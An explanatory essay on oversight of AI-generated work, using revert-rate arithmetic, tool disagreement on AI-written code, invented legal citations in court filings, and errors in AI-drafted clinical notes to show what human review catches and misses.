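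About half of all pull requests received a human approval without any comment, both before and after. A silent approval can come from a reviewer who read the code carefully and found nothing wrong, or from one who only thinks they understood it. *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* cites research in which people overestimated how well they could explain everyday devices such as sewing machines, and suggests that the same may happen with programs.

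The share of pull requests that were *reverts*, which undo earlier changes, fell slightly. We would expect the company to have undone more changes if thinner review had let many more serious bugs through. Within a week or two of an AI-written change, developers were also no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature.

He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and say that they cannot rule out slower or less visible costs. A faulty change leads to a revert only if someone notices the fault and the team decides to undo the change instead of repairing it. Ignoring reverts made for other reasons,

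revert rate = *D* × *N* × *U*,

where *D* is the share of changes that are faulty, *N* is the share of those faults that someone notices, and *U* is the share of noticed faults that lead to a revert. Suppose 10% of changes are faulty, people notice 40% of the faults, and they undo half of those changes. The revert rate is 2%. If the share of faulty changes doubles to 20% and people notice only 20% of the faults, the revert rate is still 2%. Reviewers who read less code could cause both changes at once.

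A stable revert rate is good evidence that obvious failures, such as a page that stops loading for every customer, did not surge. It is weak evidence about security holes and almost no evidence about code that works but is hard to maintain, because teams rarely undo a change for being badly organised. In the older studies, about three quarters of the problems reviewers found made code hard to maintain, so a company's reviewers could miss most of what they used to catch without any effect on its revert rate.

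Rapid growth in output also lowers the revert rate. If teams revert 2% of their changes, each a month after making it, and output grows by 20% a month, each month's reverts equal about 1.7% of that month's changes. At He's company, reverts per developer rose by an estimated factor of 1.4, but the number of pull requests rose faster.

Review at the company had become lighter for all code, and reviewers do not seem to have reviewed AI-written code more lightly than the rest. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, AI-written changes were about as likely as others to get a human review and received about 9% more comments.

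*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those that did. By June 2026, the number of human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for AI-assisted changes and to 46% for the others.

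In the open-source projects covered by *On Autopilot?* (2026), most pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without an explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got these changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. The reverse was true for changes written without AI. Projects therefore gave AI-assisted changes less scrutiny when the contributor was probably less able to spot the AI's mistakes.

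### Automated checks that disagree

Companies that replace human reviewers with software still depend on what the software can detect. Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Safety*, ran several checking tools on 8,918 programs written for 851 programming-contest tasks. People wrote 1,695 of the programs, and three AI models with freely downloadable weights wrote the rest. The checking tools are of older kinds than the AI reviewers at He's company, but the study shows how much the verdict on a program can depend on the checking method.

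*Static analysis* tools examine code without running it. *Sanitizers* check a program as it runs for violations such as writing outside the memory it has reserved. A *bounded model checker* determines mathematically whether any input could cause a violation, up to a limit on how often each loop repeats.

| Tool | AI-written programs flagged | Human-written programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| First static analyser | 33–46%, depending on the model | 45% |
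| Second static analyser | 28–34%, depending on the model | 59% |
| Sanitizers | 9.3% | 2.6% |
| Model checker, where it reached a verdict | 57% | 60% |

Taken alone, the sanitizers' results suggest that the AI-written code was much more dangerous, while the second static analyser's results suggest the opposite. The sanitizers provide the most direct evidence because they report violations that actually happened. After Mahmud and colleagues adjusted for program length and the number of tests passed, the odds of such a violation were still about twice as high for AI-written code.

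The tools also mostly flagged different programs. Among the programs that the researchers could run on test inputs, the sanitizers flagged 657 and the model checker flagged 1,280. Only 120 programs were in both groups, about 7% of all those flagged.

The small overlap makes the disagreement look larger than it is, because the model checker reached a verdict on only 40% of the programs. The sanitizers can detect only errors that occur on the inputs someone tries. A manager who sees a report with no warnings therefore needs to know which tool produced it and whether the tool finished.

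### Fake citations in court filings

Checking a program for memory violations takes special tools and some skill, but anyone can check whether a court case exists. AI models sometimes invent cases, with names, dates and quotations, and people cite them in court filings. CourtListener, a free website, lets users paste in a citation and see the case it refers to.

Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists court decisions that deal with such inventions. By 23 November 2026 it contained 2,334 cases (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people who represented themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

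In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two lawyers in New York filed a brief that cited at least six decisions ChatGPT had invented. When the court and the opposing lawyers questioned the citations, the two lawyers supplied what they said were copies of the decisions. They had gotten these from ChatGPT too, so the copies were not independent evidence that the decisions existed. The judge imposed a fine of $5,000.

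For any kind of error,

catch rate = share of outputs checked × share of errors caught when checked.

A search for an invented case finds nothing, so people who look one up catch the error close to 100% of the time. The catch rate is therefore almost the same as the share of citations that people look up. A lawyer who submits an invented case has nearly always failed to look it up, whereas a developer who misses a security hole may have examined the code closely and not recognised the problem.

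Legal training matters more for other mistakes. Hicks lists four kinds and what catches each:

| Mistake | What catches it | Who can do this |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | A citation lookup | Anyone |
| The case exists but does not support the point | A careful reading of the case | A patient reader, often one with legal training |
| A later court overturned the case | A citator, a service that tracks what later courts did with a decision | Anyone with access to one |
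| The argument gives away a point the client needed | Knowledge of the client and the case | The client's lawyer |

A lawsuit gives several people a reason to check citations. Opposing lawyers often expose fake ones, because doing so can damage the other side's case. But EDRM's *Court Suggests That Opposing Counsel Also Failed to Check Citations* (2026) describes an appeal, *Dec v. Mullin*, in which neither side caught the fake citations. One lawyer had copied citations from an earlier brief without verifying them, and some of the cases did not exist. The court criticised that lawyer and then, more gently, the opposing lawyers for not noticing.

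Other courts have begun to do the same. ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on 'non-offending counsel' for AI missteps* reports at least two cases in which judges refused fees or other relief to the lawyers on the side that had not made the mistake. Two judges also published faulty rulings after material made up by AI misled them, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*.

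In Wilkins (2026), *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors*, the engineering professor Karen Feigh explains that people who check AI work cannot easily tell when to stop, because they don't know whether there is an error, where it might be or what it would look like. This describes reviewing a long program well, but it doesn't explain why reviewers miss false citations in a brief, which has a limited number of citations that can all be checked the same way. Haste and misplaced trust are more likely explanations, and a firm could deal with both by running every citation through a lookup program before filing.

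Nobody can calculate a catch rate from the database because it leaves out invented cases that a lawyer removed before filing and those that neither the opponent nor the judge looked up. With some exceptions, Charlotin includes a court case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material.

The number of new cases fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth quarter by late November. Charlotin told Robert that the decline was largely due to better AI models and tools. If so, it doesn't show that lawyers have become more careful.

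It also doesn't show what has happened to less obvious errors. Hicks describes a test of AI-written briefs in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped strong arguments or relied on decisions that courts had since set aside. The cases they cited were real, so looking them up would have revealed nothing wrong. A judge who reads a weak argument has little reason to suspect AI, so such errors will rarely reach a database of AI mistakes.

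A Delaware case shows how someone can remove the easy error and leave the harder one. The defendants complained that a brief contained invented quotations and false statements of law (Brinsa, 2026, *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*). The next day, the lawyer responsible admitted revising the brief with AI without verifying the citations, and filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases.

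### Edited clinical notes

Clinicians who check an AI-written note about their own patient have an advantage over a judge reading a brief, because they were at the visit and can compare the note with what they remember.

Human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes by nearly 88%, according to the figures in *For the record*. Measuring this required someone to examine the notes again after the review, which hospitals do not normally do.

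AI scribes go a step further than speech recognition. They record a consultation, transcribe it and have a language model turn the transcript into a note. *For the record* gives no comparable before-and-after figure for clinicians who edit these notes, but it does report how often the drafts are wrong:

| Type of error | How common | Share that could cause major harm |
|---|---|---|
| Invented content | 1.47% of sentences in the note | 44% |
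| Omission | 3.45% of sentences in the transcript | 16.7% |

An omission is less likely than an invention to cause major harm, but a conversation has many more sentences than a note, so there are more chances for omissions. At these rates, a 200-sentence consultation summarized in a 40-sentence note would produce about seven omissions, of which about one could cause major harm. Inventions that serious would occur in only about one note in four. A clinician who checks the draft only for false statements would therefore miss most of the serious errors.

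Clinicians who write their own notes also leave things out. In one study of nurses, about half of the patient problems that came up in conversation were missing from the written record. In direct comparisons, AI was less likely than clinicians to omit information but more likely to invent it or add irrelevant detail. An AI draft can therefore be more complete than a clinician's own note but need more checking for invented or irrelevant details.

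In simulations, clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft. Several studies of AI scribes in everyday use found that notes became longer and clinicians typed a smaller share of the text. Few studies measured how much editing the drafts needed. These findings don't show how many errors clinicians catch in practice, though physicians missed most of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages to patients.

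In a comparison of several AI scribes given the same consultation, the products agreed on only 35.8% of their statements. Some of the differences would have been harmless choices about what to include. But a clinician normally sees only one draft, and can't tell from it which statements another scribe would have left out or contradicted.

The recording could settle such questions, but some products delete it automatically, and *For the record* describes deletion as preferable where appropriate. Once the recording is gone, an invented symptom becomes a hidden-information error for everyone who was not in the room, including the patient's next doctor. Even the clinician who signed the note may not remember a month later whether the patient mentioned an allergy. To learn what its clinicians miss, a hospital would have to keep some recordings, with the patients' consent, and pay someone to compare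 them with the signed notes.
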